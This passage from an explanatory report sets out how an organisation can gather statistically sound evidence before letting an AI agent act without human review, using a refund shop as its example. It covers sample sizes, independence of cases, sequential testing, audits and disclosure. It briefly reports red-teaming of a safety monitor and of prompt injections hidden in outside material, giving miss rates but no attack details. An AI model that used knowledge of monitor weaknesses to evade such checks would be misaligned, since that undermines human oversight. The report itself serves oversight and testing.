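The design is a good model for an autonomy gate because Anthropic could use the shared attacks freely but could not tune the check to the held-out ones. The main result is therefore evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks of the same general kind. The 7% miss rate is less useful because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and Anthropic doesn't report the held-out rate separately. It also doesn't give the number of attacks, which is needed to calculate a margin of error,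 or say whether the stronger check blocked more harmless actions. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing a method. Apollo expects to run further campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when AI models become more dangerous. If Anthropic learns the details of the held-out attacks in the meantime, Apollo will need new ones.

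### How many cases the shop needs

If a share p of the agent's decisions are serious errors, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is 4.9%. Finding no serious errors in 300 cases therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a serious-error rate below about 1%. The upper limit at that confidence is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

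For a shop with 1,000 decisions a month, of which the clerk changes 80, the waiting times are:

| Limit on serious errors | Clean cases needed | 10% evidence share (withholds 8 disagreements a month) | 50% evidence share (withholds 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 18 days | 4 days |
| 1% | 300 | 3 months | 18 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 months | 6 months |

Few agents will stay unchanged for 30 months. For dangers as rare as one in 1,000, the shop will have to rely more on seeded cases and on limits to what the agent can do.

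The cases also have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could take over coding agents. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models running with the automated check. If all 720 were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these would be below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to end the same way. If they always do, there are only 72 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 4%. The shop should likewise count ten complaints about one faulty batch as closer to one case than to ten.

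Small organisations have the hardest time collecting enough evidence. A shop that handles 100 refunds a month and sets aside 10% of them as evidence would need two and a half years to collect 300 cases. If it set aside half, it would have 60 in about five weeks, enough to support a limit of 5%. If the payment software caps refunds at $50, an agent at that limit would make about 5 serious errors a month and lose at most $250, which the owner may find acceptable. This doesn't work for an agent that could delete the customer database, because no cap limits the loss. An organisation that can neither collect enough evidence nor limit the harm should keep its reviewer.

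### Checking the results more than once

All of these figures apply only if the shop chooses the number of cases in advance and checks the results once. Managers usually want to check every week and stop as soon as the results are good enough.

Suppose the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1%, which the manager considers too high. The agent still has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error. If the manager orders a new batch of 300 after each failure, the chance that at least one of four batches is clean rises to 18%. If the manager instead keeps a running count and approves the agent after any 300 clean cases in a row, the agent is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,940 cases on average. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect,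 will eventually get a significant result by chance.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and make each one harder to pass. If four attempts split a 5% risk of error equally, each needs 437 clean cases instead of 300.

Sequential tests, which statisticians designed for repeated looks at the data, are more flexible. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a kind common in clinical trials, in which researchers plan a fixed number of looks and apply a stricter standard at each. One of its stopping rules suits an autonomy gate well because it ends testing as soon as researchers can be confident that the system is above or below a set threshold. Another rule, which stops once a score is known to within 2.5 points, saved 80% of the cost of a full evaluation across 206 AI models. The method assumes that averages roughly follow a bell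 curve, which is reasonable for agreement rates over hundreds of cases but not for a count of one or two serious errors.

For rare errors, the shop can use a test that works like a bet. The manager starts with an imaginary $1. Each clean case multiplies the money by about 1.008, and each serious error cuts it by 80%. The bet is fair if the true error rate is exactly 1%, and the manager loses on average if the rate is higher. A fair bet that starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. The manager can therefore check after every case and approve the agent as soon as the money reaches $20, with no more than a 5% risk of approving an agent whose error rate is 1% or higher.

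| Serious errors found | Cases needed with one planned look | Cases needed when looking after every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

The shop needs between 74 and 147 extra cases to be able to check the results as often as it likes, which is less than two months' evidence. It also no longer has to start over after an early error, as long as nobody changes the agent because of that error.

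A low error count gives little warning of failures that haven't happened yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure, using a bound that remains valid even when checked constantly. They tested it on real coding sessions in which they had identified 538 types of failure. When every session had a trusted verdict, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the estimated chance below 10%.

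They then had an inexpensive AI judge label the sessions and collected trusted verdicts for only some of them. This cut the number of trusted verdicts to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943, because the test had to allow for the judge's mistakes. The method helps an organisation that has plenty of cases but too few reviewers, not a small one that has enough reviewers but too few cases.

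### Audits after the clerk stops reviewing

Once the agent works alone, the shop should keep sending a random sample of its refunds to blind review, preferably before the shop pays them. If the rate of serious errors rises to 2%, a sample of 50 refunds a month has a 64% chance of including at least one serious error in the first month and an 87% chance by the end of the second. The sample needs to be random because reviewing only complaints would miss every customer who received too much.

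A gradual start limits the damage from any problems not found in the evidence. Lonkar suggests giving a new version a small share of the work first, with written conditions for stopping it and a named person authorized to do so. Restoring the old version doesn't recover money the new one has paid out, so the first stage should also have a low spending limit.

The rules for withdrawing autonomy should take effect without a meeting. In *Soei*'s scheme for coding agents, people sample the work of agents that run sessions on their own. At the highest level, where agents release software unattended, a decline in quality automatically revokes their permission. The decline can show up in ordinary production work or in old tests rerun after a model upgrade. For the refund shop, one confirmed serious error could be enough to bring the clerk back while someone investigates.

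### What an autonomy request should disclose

Whoever approves the request needs to be able to check how the shop kept training and evidence apart. A request for the refund agent might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds of up to $50 for damaged goods |
| Version | Model, instructions, memory and tools, all frozen on March 1 |
| Training data | Review records up to February 28, from customers in the training pool only |
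| Evidence | 380 cases from March to June, a random sample with no shared customers, orders or incidents |
| Judges | Two blind reviewers from another department, who caught 45 of 50 seeded serious errors |
| Result | No serious errors and 19 minor ones; a sequential test puts the rate of serious errors that reviewers can detect below 1% |
| Seeded tests of the agent | Refused 47 of 50 invented frauds |
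| Agreement with the clerk | 96%, for information only |
| Earlier attempts | Two versions failed; developers learned only the decisions |
| After approval | Blind review of 50 random refunds a month; any serious error restores full review |

The approver can adjust the result for the judges' catch rate. If that rate is 90%, the upper limit on the serious error rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. With only 50 seeded cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 79%, which would raise the limit to about 1.3%.

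The phrase "from another department" specifies the kind of independence, because a claim of independence means little without details. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* criticises the UK government's 2026 guidance on AI risk for asking that testers be independent of the project team without saying how independent they should be.

An approver who knows about the two failed versions can allow for the extra chances to pass by luck and demand a stricter test.

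Outsiders may also want to see the cases themselves, but publishing them would spoil them for future tests. CAISI suggests publishing the records of a representative subset and keeping the rest hidden. If even that is impossible, it recommends disclosing how the evaluators configured the test and how they checked the records for cheating.
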